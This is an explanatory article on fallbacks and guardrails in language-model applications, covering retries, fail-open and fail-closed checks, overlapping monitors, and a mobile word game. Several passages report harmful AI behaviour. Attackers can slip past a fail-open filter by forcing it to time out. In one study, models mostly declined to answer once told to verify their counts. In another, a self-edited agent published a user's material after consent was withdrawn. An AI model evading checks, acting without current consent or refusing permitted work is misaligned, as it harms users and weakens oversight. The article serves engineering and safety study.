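# Fallback prompts and guardrails in applications built on large language models

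## What fallbacks and guardrails do

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to text. Companies build chatbots, coding assistants, search tools and games around these models, mostly by sending requests over the internet to a provider such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google and showing the user some version of the response. Sometimes no response arrives, or the response is wrong, is in a format the rest of the software cannot use, or answers a request the application should have refused.

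A guardrail is a check outside the model's answer that inspects an input, output or action and can stop or change it. A fallback is what the application does when its normal path fails or a guardrail stops it. For example, a bank's chatbot might have a guardrail that searches outgoing answers for account numbers, and a fallback that replaces any answer containing one with the bank's telephone number. The signal that sets off a fallback is called the trigger, which in this example is a match on an account number.

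### The parts of an application

The text a user types is the user message. The application or the provider places a system prompt before it, with standing instructions that guide how the model interprets inputs and generates responses (*AI Ethics by Design*, 2024). In a longer conversation, the application usually sends the earlier messages too, so the model's answer depends on how accurately the application has kept them.

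Many applications also give the model tools, which are functions that do things such as look up an order or delete a file. The model only proposes the call. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* describes how this works for the company's Claude models. The reply ends with a label for tool use, the application's code runs the function and returns the result, and the model continues from there. An agent is a system that works through a task in a loop of such calls.

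Checks can sit at any of these points. The guardrail library in OpenAI's *Quickstart* has one stage that runs before the model call (to mask personal data, for example), one that runs alongside it (to detect attempts to get around the rules) and one that inspects the finished answer. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) puts its guardrails around tool calls. They pass each proposed call, block it, or return corrective feedback, such as a note that a required parameter is missing. The agent uses this feedback to revise its plan and try again, up to a set limit. Some checks are a few lines of ordinary code. Others are classifiers, which are separate models or programs that sort requests, outputs or actions into allowed and flagged.

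Ordinary code sends the request, reads the reply and checks whether it is usable. *Validation, Errors, and Fallbacks*, a course chapter from Aalto University in Finland, recommends checking whatever later code depends on. For example, if the next function needs a text summary and a list of risks, the code should confirm that the reply contains both before passing it on.

### Which failures raise an error

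Web services report the outcome of each request with a status code. 200 means success, codes in the 400s mean a problem with the request, and codes in the 500s mean a problem on the server. Much of the difficulty with language models comes from failures that return a 200 code.

| Trouble | Example | Is there an error? |
|---|---|---|
| No response | The provider is overloaded, or the application has exceeded its quota | Usually yes |
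| Malformed output | A missing field, or an answer that breaks off halfway | Only if the application's code checks for it |
| Worse answers after a change | A new model version follows the old instructions less well | No |
| Decay over a long conversation | The model loses track of an early instruction | No |
| Request outside the permitted range | A customer asks a shop's chatbot for malware | Depends on the provider |

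Outages are comparatively easy to detect because the API usually returns an error code. Anthropic's *Claude API errors* lists separate codes for an exceeded rate limit (429), an internal fault (500), a timeout (504) and an overloaded service (529). But when the provider streams an answer piece by piece, an error can occur after the API has returned the success code (200), and an application that checks only the status code will miss it.

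Providers report refusals in different ways. When one of Anthropic's safety classifiers declines a request, the API returns HTTP status 200, which indicates success, and gives "refusal" as the reason for stopping. It also returns 200 for an answer cut off at its length limit. Microsoft's cloud service, which runs a content filter around the models it hosts, returns a 400 error for a blocked prompt but a 200 with a "content_filter" label for a blocked answer. A developer who switches between the two without rewriting the error handling may treat a refusal as an empty but valid answer.

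Pandey and Singh (2026), in *FailureAtlas*, call failures "loud" if standard monitoring detects them and "silent" if they return a 200 and pass every health check. In one silent case from their own stress tests, two processes serving the same conversation each read the history, added a turn and wrote the history back, so the later write erased the earlier one. The model received a history with missing turns and its answers got slightly worse, but every request reported success. Pandey and Singh noticed only because they happened to be measuring how well the model kept to its persona. Their catalogue's category for changes in the model's own behaviour, such as drift between versions, has no entries. They write that such failures are widely discussed but hard to document reproducibly. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) includes version drift and degradation near the model's context limit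 among its fifteen failure modes, and finds that existing benchmarks give little insight into stability or drift.

Fluent false answers, which researchers call hallucinations, are also silent failures. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, notes that they frequently carry no indication that the content is made up. They can also turn a visible failure into a silent one. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, describes a personal-assistant system in which a logging bug saved an error page where news items should have been. The model wrote an industry analysis of a "platform crisis" at the AI company Hugging Face, and the system sent it to the user as a routine digest. Wu calls this "fail-plausible". Across 22 incidents in eight weeks, people reading the output caught about 70% of the silent failures, while the system's 4,286 unit tests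 kept passing through most of them. The data come from one system, and Wu counted only incidents that had a silent phase, so the 70% figure describes how such failures are discovered, not how common they are.

### The fallbacks, from most function kept to least

Software engineers had a narrower vocabulary before language models. In Amazon's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, the engineer Jacob Gabrielson distinguishes a retry (do the same thing again), a failover (do it on another copy of the system) and a fallback (reach the same result by a different mechanism). People who build on language models tend to use "fallback" for the whole range, roughly in this order:

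1. Retry. The application sends the same request again. This keeps everything if the fault was temporary. Anthropic's client library does it twice by default for connection errors, rate limits and server errors, with growing pauses between attempts.
2. Fallback prompt. The same model gets a second set of instructions, usually stricter or simpler.
3. Another model. The request goes to a different model, which may be stronger, weaker or merely available.
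4. Fixed fallback. Ordinary code supplies a prepared answer or action, with no model involved.
5. A person. Someone reviews the case or takes over the conversation.
6. Shutdown. The application switches the feature off, or stops altogether.

The order is only a guide. A person may give a better answer than any model but may not reply until the next day, and a good fixed answer can be better than a bad generated one.

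Whether a retry helps depends on its timing and on the fault. In Pandey and Singh's tests, a provider had a momentary fault and 100 agents all retried at the same fixed interval. Together they exceeded the provider's rate limit on every attempt, and a quarter of the requests failed permanently. Using progressively longer pauses with some random variation avoids this. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested agents whose tools returned faulty data without an error. When the fault occurred once and then cleared, sending every call twice completed 60.4% of tasks, compared with 47.6% for the paper's more elaborate guard. If the fault persists, the repeated call returns the same bad data.

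"Fallback prompt" has two largely unrelated meanings. It can mean the tighter instructions an application uses when it tries again after the model gives a bad answer. *Less Is More* (2026), a study of a small model inside a mobile word game, calls this approach progressive prompt hardening. The term can also mean a spare prompt for an application that fetches its prompts from a separate service while running. Langfuse, one such service, lets developers write a spare copy into the code for cases where the fetch fails and no saved version exists, according to its documentation page *Guaranteed Availability*. A marker on the prompt shows when the spare is in use, which matters because the copy may be months behind the version it replaces. Langfuse also offers the option of fetching every prompt at startup and exiting if one is missing, but advises that most applications need neither measure.

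Instructions written for one model may work poorly with another, so *Fallbacks*, a guide to the widely used programming library LangChain, recommends changing the prompt along with the model. It suggests switching models during outages, when an input is too long for the first model, and when the code cannot parse a cheap model's answer. It also warns that the library's built-in retries can keep calling the failing model, so that the application never reaches the fallback. When a Claude model refuses a request, Anthropic recommends trying another Claude model, which usually responds.

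Gabrielson's article is mostly an argument against fallbacks. Code that runs only in an emergency is hard to test, can itself fail and can make the emergency worse. Around 2001, Amazon's website kept shipping times in a cache, a fast temporary store, and its servers were designed to query the main database directly if the cache failed. When all the caches failed at about the same time, the direct queries locked up the database, which took down the whole website and stopped Amazon's warehouses around the world. Without the fallback, customers would have seen pages with no shipping times. Gabrielson recommends running the backup path all the time so that engineers know it works.

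This objection applies most to fallbacks for rare outages. A fallback that receives a few percent of ordinary traffic runs every day, but its failures can still go unnoticed. In one of Wu's incidents, a component could not find a file, fell back to an unfiltered mode and stayed there for five days, and no one read the log line that recorded the change. A fallback can also start too late. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) points out that a monitor supervising an action in progress must hand over early enough for the fallback to prevent the harm.

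### Failing open and failing closed

A guardrail, often a separate model on a separate server, can crash or take too long. When that happens, the application can fail open, letting traffic through unchecked, or fail closed, stopping traffic until the check works again.

Microsoft's content filter fails open, meaning that a request completes unfiltered when the filter is down or too slow. The response includes a note saying so, but an application that doesn't check for the note will treat the answer as filtered. OpenAI's library also continues by default when a guardrail cannot run, and reports that the guardrail was not triggered. OpenAI calls this mode "fail-safe", although elsewhere in engineering the term usually means that a device enters a safe state when it fails. The stricter option, "fail-secure", raises an error.

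Defaults differ even within one product. LiteLLM is a gateway, a program that passes an application's requests to many model providers. Its connection to a security scanner from Palo Alto Networks fails closed by default, according to LiteLLM's *PANW Prisma AIRS*. Its connection to a competing scanner fails open by default, according to LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail*.

The Palo Alto connection also handles failures differently depending on their cause. When set to fail open, it lets a request through with the label "unscanned" after a timeout, a network fault or a scanner overload, but still blocks it if the password is wrong or the security profile is invalid. This makes sense because a timeout tends to clear up, whereas an application that failed open on a wrong password would run without a guardrail until somebody corrected the password.

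When a guardrail fails, whether the application should continue without the check (fail open) or stop (fail closed) depends on the harm that could result. A word game can show an unchecked hint with little risk, but a program that transfers money should probably wait. Failing open also lets an attacker bypass the filter by making it time out.

Some guardrails fail open with no visible sign. Wu found 67 checks that had been running empty commands for months and reporting no problem. The system's operators now deliberately introduce faults to test whether each guardrail triggers.

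### What false alarms cost

A guardrail can fail by letting through a harmful or faulty case (a false negative) or by flagging a harmless one (a false positive).

An application handles 100,000 requests a day, and 0.5% of them get a bad answer. A check catches 90% of the bad answers and wrongly flags 2% of the good ones. Every flagged answer goes to a fallback.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
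|---|---|---|---|
| Bad answers | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Good answers | 1,990 | 97,510 | 99,500 |
| Total | 2,440 | 97,560 | 100,000 |

Only 450 of the 2,440 fallbacks, about 18%, are warranted. Good answers outnumber bad ones by 199 to 1, so even a fairly accurate check produces more flags by wrongly flagging 2% of the good answers than by catching most of the bad ones. If 5% of answers were bad, about 70% of the same check's flags would be correct. Cutting the false positive rate from 2% to 0.2% would have nearly the same effect.

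The effect on users depends on the fallback. If it serves 80% of the wrongly diverted users well, the other 20%, or 398 people a day, miss a good answer they would otherwise have received.

The overall quality of the application is then

Q = (1 − t)·Qp + t·Qf

where t is the share of requests diverted to the fallback, Qp the quality of the undiverted answers and Qf the quality of the fallback's answers. With quality measured as the share of users served well, t is 2.44% and Qp is 97,510 out of 97,560, or 99.95%. If the fallback does equally well for everyone it receives, Qf is 80%, and Q comes to 99.46%. With no guardrail at all it would be 99.5%. The fallback rescues 360 of the 450 users who would have had a bad answer and fails 398 who would have had a good one, which leaves 38 more people badly served than before.

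The guardrail can still be useful, because the formula counts a dangerous instruction and an unhelpful apology as equal failures. In this example, the guardrail reduces total harm if a bad answer does more than about 1.1 times as much harm as a poor fallback. The ratio is surely far higher for medical advice or a deleted database, but it may be lower for a dull joke.

The formula can also mislead anyone who compares Qf directly with Qp, because diverted requests are not typical. In the example, the original answer was good for 1,990 of the 2,440 diverted requests, so the fallback has to beat 82%, not 99.95%. To measure this figure in practice, a developer has to know how the main model would have answered the requests it never got to finish.

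A guardrail can also have a very low false-negative rate by stopping almost everything. In the experiments with silent tool faults, three leading models with no guard reported a wrong count in 59% to 89% of runs with a fault. When the models were told to verify the count themselves, wrong answers fell to 4.5%. But accuracy on runs without a fault fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because the models mostly declined to answer.

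### Two checks are rarely worth two

An obvious way to catch some of the 50 missed answers is to add another check. Safety engineers call this defence in depth, and *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) explains it with the usual comparison to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens only if the holes line up. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), if each layer misses a share mᵢ of the attacks and the layers fail independently, the share that gets past all of them is the product of the mᵢ.

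Suppose checks A and B each miss 10% of bad answers. If their errors are independent, B misses 10% of what A missed, so 1% of bad answers get through, or 5 a day in the example above. If B tends to miss the same bad answers as A, and so misses half of what A missed, 5% get through, or 25 a day. Testing B alone can't distinguish these cases, because its overall miss rate is 10% in both.

Adding a second check also increases false alarms, because either check can raise one. If A and B each independently flag 2% of good answers, together they flag 3.96%, and the number of false alarms rises from 1,990 to about 3,940.

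Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often real checks miss the same actions, using 1,119 labelled agent actions, of which 560 should have been blocked. One check used 174 text patterns, and the others were language models acting as judges. The patterns missed 13.4% of the 560 and one judge missed 10.5%. If those misses were independent, 1.4% of the 560 would get past both checks, and the measured rate was 1.3%. For two judges that each missed 10.5%, independence would give a joint miss rate of 1.1%, but 5.2% got past both.

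Yang expresses this as a number of layers by dividing the logarithm of the joint miss rate by the logarithm of the layers' geometric mean miss rate. Two independent checks score 2. Pairs of judges scored between 1.2 and 1.6, and the patterns paired with a judge scored between 1.8 and 2.1. A layer's accuracy on its own poorly predicted what it added. An extra set of patterns cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth but caught nothing the judges had missed.

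This result comes from a test in which nobody tried to evade the checks, and an attacker who knows the patterns can avoid them. The patterns also missed 52.9% in one of the three collections of actions, which came from a field they did not target. Yang could not determine how much of the judges' overlap comes from similar training and how much from some cases being hard for any check.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) discusses software written by models in light of an older experiment, in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had people write the same program independently. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. A recent test with code from twelve language models found the same, and a majority vote among five of them gave less than half of the gain in reliability that independent errors would have given. Buying the judge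 from another company does not fully solve the problem. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) reports that models from different providers make correlated errors, and that judges prefer text they generated themselves.

A check that uses a different method works better, and it works best where the rules are exact. *Maximizing LLM Utility* describes a robot that stacks blocks according to plans from GPT-4. A conventional program approves a plan only if it obeys the rules and reaches the goal, so the robot never executes GPT-4's invalid plans. No such program exists for judging whether a reply to an upset customer is good.

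In those cases the last layer is often a person, which makes catches harder to count. One of Yang's judges referred 47 of the 560 actions for human review. Changing whether a referral counted as a catch or a miss reversed five of the study's conclusions, each time in favour of the judge that referred most. The right score depends on whether someone is available to review the referrals, and Yang had no data on that.

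## Stricter retry prompts and fixed answers in a mobile word game

Palabrita is an Android game in which the player has six attempts to guess a hidden word, with written hints. Its developer, William Oliveira, added a language model that runs on the phone without an internet connection, and described the work in *Less Is More*. The game uses one of two small models, depending on the phone's memory: Gemma 4 E2B, with about 2.6 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), or Qwen3 0.6B, with about 600 million.

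In the first version, the model had to generate a whole puzzle, including the word, its category, its difficulty and five hints. After five days of failures and fixes, the model's only task was to write three hints about a word that ordinary code had chosen. Oliveira's failure rates are estimates from this development work, not results of controlled tests.

### Reading a badly formatted reply

The second-day version of the game might ask for a five-letter Spanish word and some hints in JSON, a text format that labels each value so that software can read it. The model might return "ventana", which has seven letters, label it "palabra" rather than "word", and wrap everything in a code fence, the backticks that mark a block of code on many websites. Oliveira saw all three faults, though not necessarily in one reply.

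The game's code tries to repair the reply before asking for another. It removes corrupted characters and the code fence, then tries to read the JSON. If that fails, it looks for a JSON object inside the surrounding text. As a last step, it ignores the labels and uses the type of each value, so it treats a list of sentences as the hints and a short string as the word. In this case, that step finds "ventana".

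About 15–20% of the Qwen3 0.6B replies that the game could read needed that last step. Recovering a reply this way avoids another call to the model, but it can also hide a failure, because the code guesses that the first short string is the word. If a reply gave the category "animal" before the word "gato" (cat), the player could have to guess "animal" from hints about a cat.

### Telling the model what it got wrong

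The next check counts the letters and rejects "ventana". The retry prompt includes the reason ("word has 7 letters but we asked for 5"), the rule again and a request for a different word. The code also adds a list of rejected words to the prompt, because the model often returned the same word again.

Oliveira reports that stricter retry prompts worked much better than repeating the original request, but gives no figures for the difference. The first design needed an average of 2.5 attempts per accepted puzzle and took more than two minutes to generate seven puzzles on a Pixel 7 Pro.

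Ray and Goyal (2026) tested what a retry message should contain in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*. Two models played 50 short text adventures, submitting a plan of up to four commands each time. If the game rejected a command, the model got a message and tried again, with four calls in total.

| Content of the retry message | Games won by Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Games won by Llama 3.1 8B |
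|---|---|---|
| The original error only | 14 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| Which command failed, and where | 18 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| The same, plus valid commands, in prose | 35 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| The same, plus valid commands, in JSON | 36 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

Most of the gain came from listing valid commands. More retries did not help when the error message was poor. On a subset of 15 games, models given only the original error message won no more games with eight calls than with four.

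Palabrita's message identifies the rule the model broke but includes no valid words. To supply some, the code would need its own list of five-letter words. With that list, it could choose the word without the model, as Oliveira eventually had it do.

Including an error message can also make a retry less effective. *Failing to Explore* (2026), which tested models on interactive search tasks, found that repeating the request without showing the error worked better, because models that saw the error often repeated the invalid query. Palabrita's list of rejected words guards against the same repetition.

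### What each stricter prompt added

Oliveira made the prompts stricter from one version of the game to the next, after seeing each kind of failure. But within a single request, the first version became more lenient. It tried the standard prompt, then told the model its reply was invalid, then sent a simpler prompt with looser limits.

| Prompt version | What it adds | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
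| Original | Tells the model to answer through a "provided function", which did not exist | None |
| Format rules | Only JSON, no code fences, labels in English | Code fences fell from most replies to about 20–30% |
| Emphasis | "CRITICAL" before the length rule, and an instruction to count the letters | No separate figure |
| Worked example | "estufa" has six letters and would be rejected | With the emphasis, wrong lengths fell from 30–50% to about 10–15% |
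| Full language name | "Brazilian Portuguese" instead of "pt" | No figure |
| Hints only | Supplies the word, asks for three short hints and states the language three times | Wrong words fell to zero, because the model no longer chose them |

Oliveira found that the worked example helped more than the instruction to count carefully. But even with the strictest prompt, between one in ten and one in seven words had the wrong length. No wording made the models count letters reliably, whereas ordinary code can check a word's length in one line.

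### A fresh session and a smaller task

Palabrita generated several puzzles in one conversation, so that corrections to one puzzle could help with the next. But the hints became repetitive after about three puzzles with Qwen3 0.6B and five to seven with Gemma 4 E2B. Oliveira noticed this in about 15 sessions of manual testing and did not measure it further.

The fix was to start a new conversation at fixed intervals, which clears the old text but also removes the corrections. Oliveira first set the interval to three puzzles and then to five, because the game made puzzles in batches of five or ten. Qwen3 0.6B began to deteriorate before five puzzles, and the paper has no quality measurements for either setting.

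Reducing the task helped most. As an illustration, if each field in a reply has an independent 85% chance of being right, all seven fields of the original puzzle are right 0.85⁷ = 32% of the time, and two fields are right 0.85² = 72% of the time. Real errors are not independent, since one code fence can spoil every field at once. Oliveira also had practical reasons to cut fields, because the game never used the category and the fourth and fifth hints were usually poor.

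On the last day, Oliveira changed the game to pick the word from lists that ship with it. The time per puzzle fell from 15–30 seconds to one or two.

### Hints written by code

If the model still fails to produce usable hints, the game shows three fixed ones. In English they are "It is something people know", "It can be found in everyday life" and the number of letters in the word. These hints don't depend on the model, so the game works even if every call to it fails.

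The fixed hints are also nearly useless. The first two fit almost any common noun, and in a game like this the player can usually see the number of letters. This is acceptable because the hints are optional and the player can still solve the puzzle from the coloured feedback on each guess. Oliveira suggests that players may not notice the difference, but reports no test with players and no figure for how often the fixed hints appear.

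### A repair loop across nine models

Larger models also break format. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) tested nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic on general and financial questions. In each run, the model had to identify the people and things in the question, gather facts about them, and write an answer. The prompt for each of these three steps included a schema, which lists the required fields and their limits, such as a maximum of 400 characters for the answer.

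Verma's repair loop works as follows:

1. The model replies, and a program called Pydantic checks the reply against the schema.
2. If the check fails, the code adds the reply and the error messages to the conversation and asks again.
3. After three failed retries, the run stops.

Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest Anthropic model in the study, accounted for most of the failures.

| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Other eight models | Total |
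|---|---|---|---|
| First attempts | 475 | 2,421 | 2,896 |
| Failed first attempts | 475 | 229 | 704 |
| Later repaired | 451 | 228 | 679 |
| Completed runs | 142 of 166 | 806 of 807 | 948 of 973 |
| Calls per completed run | 9.4 | 3.3 | 4.2 |

A run with no failures takes three calls, so the loop increased the number of calls by about 10% for the other eight models and roughly tripled it for Haiku. Verma does not report running time or the number of tokens used (the pieces of text that providers charge for). Token use probably rose by more than the number of calls did, because each retry resends the earlier replies and error messages.

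The loop repaired 96% of failed first attempts, but some of those might have succeeded on a second try without any error message. Verma did not include a comparison group that retried without one. *3DCodeBench* (2026), a test of models that write code for 3D modelling, counts recoveries from a fresh attempt separately from those that used the error message.

### Errors hidden under other errors

All of Haiku's first attempts had a code fence, although the prompt forbade it. After one error message, about half of the second attempts were valid, and by the third attempt the fences were gone. Every remaining failure was caused by a field that exceeded its length limit.

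In all 24 of Haiku's incomplete runs, those fields were too long from the start, and the first reply broke the same limit as the last. But Pydantic could not parse the JSON because of the fence, so its first two error messages reported only invalid JSON. In 23 of those runs, the model received the length error once, with one attempt left.

Palabrita's parser avoids this problem by removing the fence before checking anything else. When Verma removed the fences from the stored replies of all nine models, 48% of the fenced failures were valid. The other 52% had another error, which could then have been reported in a retry message. Verma recommends building the message this way but did not test whether it leads to more repairs.

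The remaining incomplete run came from GPT-4o mini. It kept breaking a rule about identifiers that was not in the original prompt, even after the error messages stated it explicitly.

Some failures occur because a rule is too strict. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often wrote notes of 251 to 315 characters when the limit was 250. When Verma checked the same replies against higher limits, all 18 length failures passed and the overall failure rate fell from 15.7% to 5.6%. If the application can accept slightly longer notes, raising the limit avoids these failures without another model call.

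Verma also tried stricter prompts on Haiku. Haiku used a code fence in 49% of attempts with the ordinary prompt, 34% with forceful rules and 25% with examples of right and wrong formatting. This fits Oliveira's impression that examples work better than rules. However, Verma ran the prompts at different times and on unmatched sets of questions, and draws no conclusion about which is best. The total failure rate fell less, from 65% to 52% with the rules and 50% with the examples, because many replies were still too long.

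Many providers offer a structured-output mode, which prevents the model from producing text that breaks the required format. Verma did not test these modes but points out that they cannot enforce every rule. For example, if two fields must agree, the application still has to check that afterwards.

### How many retries to allow

Three retries is a common limit. Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026) tested this limit in *Is Three the Magic Number?*, using three inexpensive models in tools that write, test or translate software and allowing up to ten repairs. The first three or four repairs produced most of the gain, and improvements were close to zero after the fifth to seventh.

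A retry can look more useful than it is. In one of their comparisons, a coding tool's first repair raised the number of completed tasks by 5% when the original prompt included the tests that the code had to pass, and by 871% when it didn't. Most of the larger gain came from information that the developer could have supplied at the start.

Whether a retry works also depends on the type of error. *What Drives Recovery in Agentic Text-to-Cypher?* (2026) studied a loop that repairs database queries. The loop fixed 88% of the errors in which a query did not match the structure of the database, but none of the 31 pure syntax errors. An application that records which types of error its loop never fixes can send them straight to the next fallback.

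### How often the fallback runs

*REASONING COMPILER* (Tang, Priebe and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to speed up the programs that run neural networks. At each step the model proposes changes to the program, and the system discards any that are invalid. If all are invalid, the system falls back to an ordinary search method with no language model.

| Model | Steps that used the fallback |
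|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0% |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.08% |
| DeepSeek-Distill 32B | 0.17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.5% |
| DeepSeek-Distill 7B | 17.2% |

A high fallback rate did not prevent a good result. On one of the test programs, the 7B model was behind GPT-4o mini after 36 trials (a 4.9-times speedup against 7.1) but slightly ahead after 600 (11.6 against 11.3). The ordinary search is itself a competent method, and the system scores every proposal before using it, whichever method produced it.

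Settings can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026), a Llama model gave unreadable answers for 15.1% of tickets in one configuration. The developers had limited replies to 64 tokens, and the model used them up on a conversational introduction before reaching the JSON. A higher limit or a shorter introduction would help more here than a better fallback.

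Tran and Dinh (2026), in *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, found an even larger effect from a model's thinking mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before answering. Their task, in a research contest, was to sort politicians' answers into nine categories, such as "Explicit" for a direct answer and "Dodging" for a change of subject. Without thinking mode, their version of Qwen3-32B gave no readable category for 117 of 308 answers (38%). With it, the model gave a readable category for all 100 answers tested from the same set and 99 of 100 from another. Thinking mode was four to five times slower, taking about 100 minutes for 100 answers.

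### When the default looks like a real answer

When Tran and Dinh's code found no category in a reply, it recorded "Explicit", the most common category in the training data. This default looks the same as a prediction by the model, whereas Palabrita's fixed hints are recognisable as generic.

Some of these defaults are correct by chance. Of the 308 test answers, 91 were Explicit, so a program that always returned Explicit, the default, would be 29.5% accurate. If the 117 unreadable cases had the same share of Explicit answers, about 35 of them would count as correct predictions.

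The default also distorts the comparison between categories. It lowers recall, the share of a category's true answers that the system labels correctly, for the other eight categories. It raises recall for Explicit because every truly Explicit answer among the unreadable cases is labeled correctly. Tran and Dinh write that it may also inflate precision, the share of "Explicit" labels that are correct. Precision would be higher than if the unreadable cases were left out only if the model's own "Explicit" labels were correct less often than the defaults, which are correct about 30% of the time.

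The contest used macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each category and averages the nine results. Always answering "Explicit" would score about 0.05. Qwen3-32B scored 0.07 without thinking mode, and 0.24 with it on the sample of 100. Tran and Dinh attribute the score of 0.07 to unreadable replies, but the code found a category in the other 191 replies, and the score would have been much higher if those had been reasonably accurate. The code may have misread some of them, since its last step before the default accepts any category name that appears anywhere in the reply.

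The same thing can happen in a working application. If a help desk's software files every unreadable reply from the model under the most common type of complaint, complaints of that type will seem to increase whenever the model's formatting gets worse. The simplest remedy is to record "no answer" as a separate value and count how often it occurs, even if the user sees a default.

The count also lets a developer estimate how much the missing answers could affect the results. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) collected 52,500 yes-or-no judgments from seven models, the smallest of which gave unreadable output 23% of the time. The study calculated each model's error rate with the unreadable judgments counted as yes, counted as no, and left out. The choice of method changed the error rate by less than two percentage points for five of the models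 and by up to 6.1 points for the other two.

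## Experiments that measure the fallback separately

Researchers usually publish one score for a whole system, covering both the main model's answers and the fallback's. To find out what the fallback contributes, they have to count how often it runs and score its answers separately, or test several fallbacks on the same failures.

### A fallback proved to follow the rules

*SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) attaches an exact rule, called a specification, to every call an agent makes to a language model. For a school maths question, the specification requires a well-formed expression. For a customer-service agent, it requires every proposed tool call to follow company policy, such as confirming the customer's identity before opening an account.

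Each call works as follows:

1. The model answers, and a program checks the answer against the specification.
2. If the answer passes, the agent uses it.
3. If it fails, the code adds the broken parts of the specification to the prompt and asks again, for up to five answers in total.
4. If all five fail, ordinary code returns a fixed fallback.

A separate language model writes the fallback while designing the agent. The system accepts the design only if Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, can prove that the fallback meets the specification for every valid input. Every output has therefore either passed the check or come from the proven fallback. This guarantee holds however badly the agent's model answers, even after further training.

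The proof relies on facts that the developers supply, including that company policy always permits transferring a customer to a person. If that were wrong, the proof would not reveal it.

Banerjee and colleagues report fallback results for five benchmarks. In HumanEvalDafny and DafnyBench, the agent adds annotations to a program so that Dafny can prove it correct, and must not change the program itself. τ²-Retail and τ²-Airline simulate customer service. In GSM-Symbolic, the agent writes formulas that answer school maths questions. The gains below are in percentage points over the best competing system.

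| Benchmark | Fixed fallback | How often it ran | Accuracy alone | Gain | Gain without fallback cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEvalDafny | The program, unchanged | 5.1% | 5.1% | 10.1 | 8.1 |
| DafnyBench | The program, unchanged | 7.9% | 29.3% | 7.5 | 5.9 |
| τ²-Retail | Transfer to a person | 15.6% | 5.2% | 11.4 | 10.6 |
| τ²-Airline | Transfer to a person | 21.6% | 5.4% | 13.2 | 9.7 |
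| GSM-Symbolic | The answer "0" | 2.1% | 0.0% | 21.3 | 21.3 |

On τ²-Airline, the fallback ran in 21.6% of conversations. An agent that only transferred customers would have resolved 5.4% of them. The whole system beat its best competitor by 13.2 points, and by 9.7 points when the fallback cases were excluded, so most of the gain came from conversations the model handled. Banerjee and colleagues attribute the gains to the specifications, which rule out bad designs before deployment.

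These are small tests. τ²-Airline had at most 40 test conversations, so the fallback ran in about eight of them, and a gain of 13.2 points amounts to about five conversations. On GSM-Symbolic, the fallback ran once.

The competing systems differ from SEVerA in more than their fallbacks, so a version of SEVerA without specifications is a closer comparison. On τ²-Airline, that version resolved 44.7% of conversations and broke company policy in 25.5%, while the full system resolved 52.6% and never broke policy.

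The "accuracy alone" column shows how accurate a fallback is when it answers every case. The cases that normally reach a fallback are not typical, so its accuracy on them can differ. On HumanEvalDafny, 97.0% of the system's final outputs were correct and 5.1% came from the fallback. Even if all the incorrect outputs (3.0%) came from the fallback, at least two in five of its outputs must have been correct. Those programs needed no annotations, because the fallback returns the program unchanged, and an unchanged program counts as correct only if Dafny can already prove it.

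A weak fallback also matters less when the system needs it less often. On HumanEvalDafny, leaving the broken parts of the specification out of the retry prompts raised the fallback rate from 5.1% to 9.1% and lowered accuracy from 97.0% to 88.8%. Accuracy fell by about twice as many percentage points as the fallback rate rose, so the error messages probably improved some of the accepted answers too.

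### Why following the rules is not enough

The answer "0" is a well-formed expression, so it meets the specification for every maths question, but it was never the right answer in this test. Similarly, transferring the customer to a person never breaks company policy. An agent that took no actions would never break it either. These specifications rule out particular errors, but none of them requires the agent to change the customer's flight.

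A stricter specification would not easily solve this. The fallback has to meet the specification without a model, so in practice developers can guarantee only what simple code can do. If the specification required the correct answer, ordinary code would have to find it, and the application would have little need for the model.

Some fallbacks preserve part of the rejected answer. In another of the tasks, a small neural network outputs a number that must lie within a given range, and the fallback moves any number outside the range to the nearest limit. If the range is 1.0 to 1.5 and the network outputs 1.7, the program uses 1.5. This probably does less damage than substituting a constant such as 0, because it still reflects that the network's answer was high.

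Banerjee and colleagues also prove that adding the check and the fallback to a model cannot lower its total score. The proof assumes that any output that meets the specification scores higher than any output that breaks it. That assumption is reasonable if breaking the specification means giving an improper refund, but less so if an agent skips a required lookup but still books the right flight, because the customer may prefer that to waiting for a person.

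### When every proposed repair fails

A fallback can replace a faulty program as well as a faulty answer. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents whose code is repeatedly rewritten by a language model called the editor. The code determines whether the agent has permission to act, and the rewrites are usually meant to make it cheaper to run.

In one recorded fault, an agent needed a user's consent to publish material. Its code had been edited to store that consent and reuse it, which reduced the number of checks. In a test with four requests, the user withdrew consent after the second, but the agent published the material for all four. A repaired version checked for consent before every request. It published the material for the first two and refused the others, but the added checks increased its usage from 16 units to 50.

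In each round, the editor proposes two new versions, and the system tests them along with the current one. A version passes if it takes no unauthorised action and completes all the permitted work. The system chooses among the versions that pass. If none passes, it must either keep the current version, even though it has just failed, or restore the original program, which was correct at the start.

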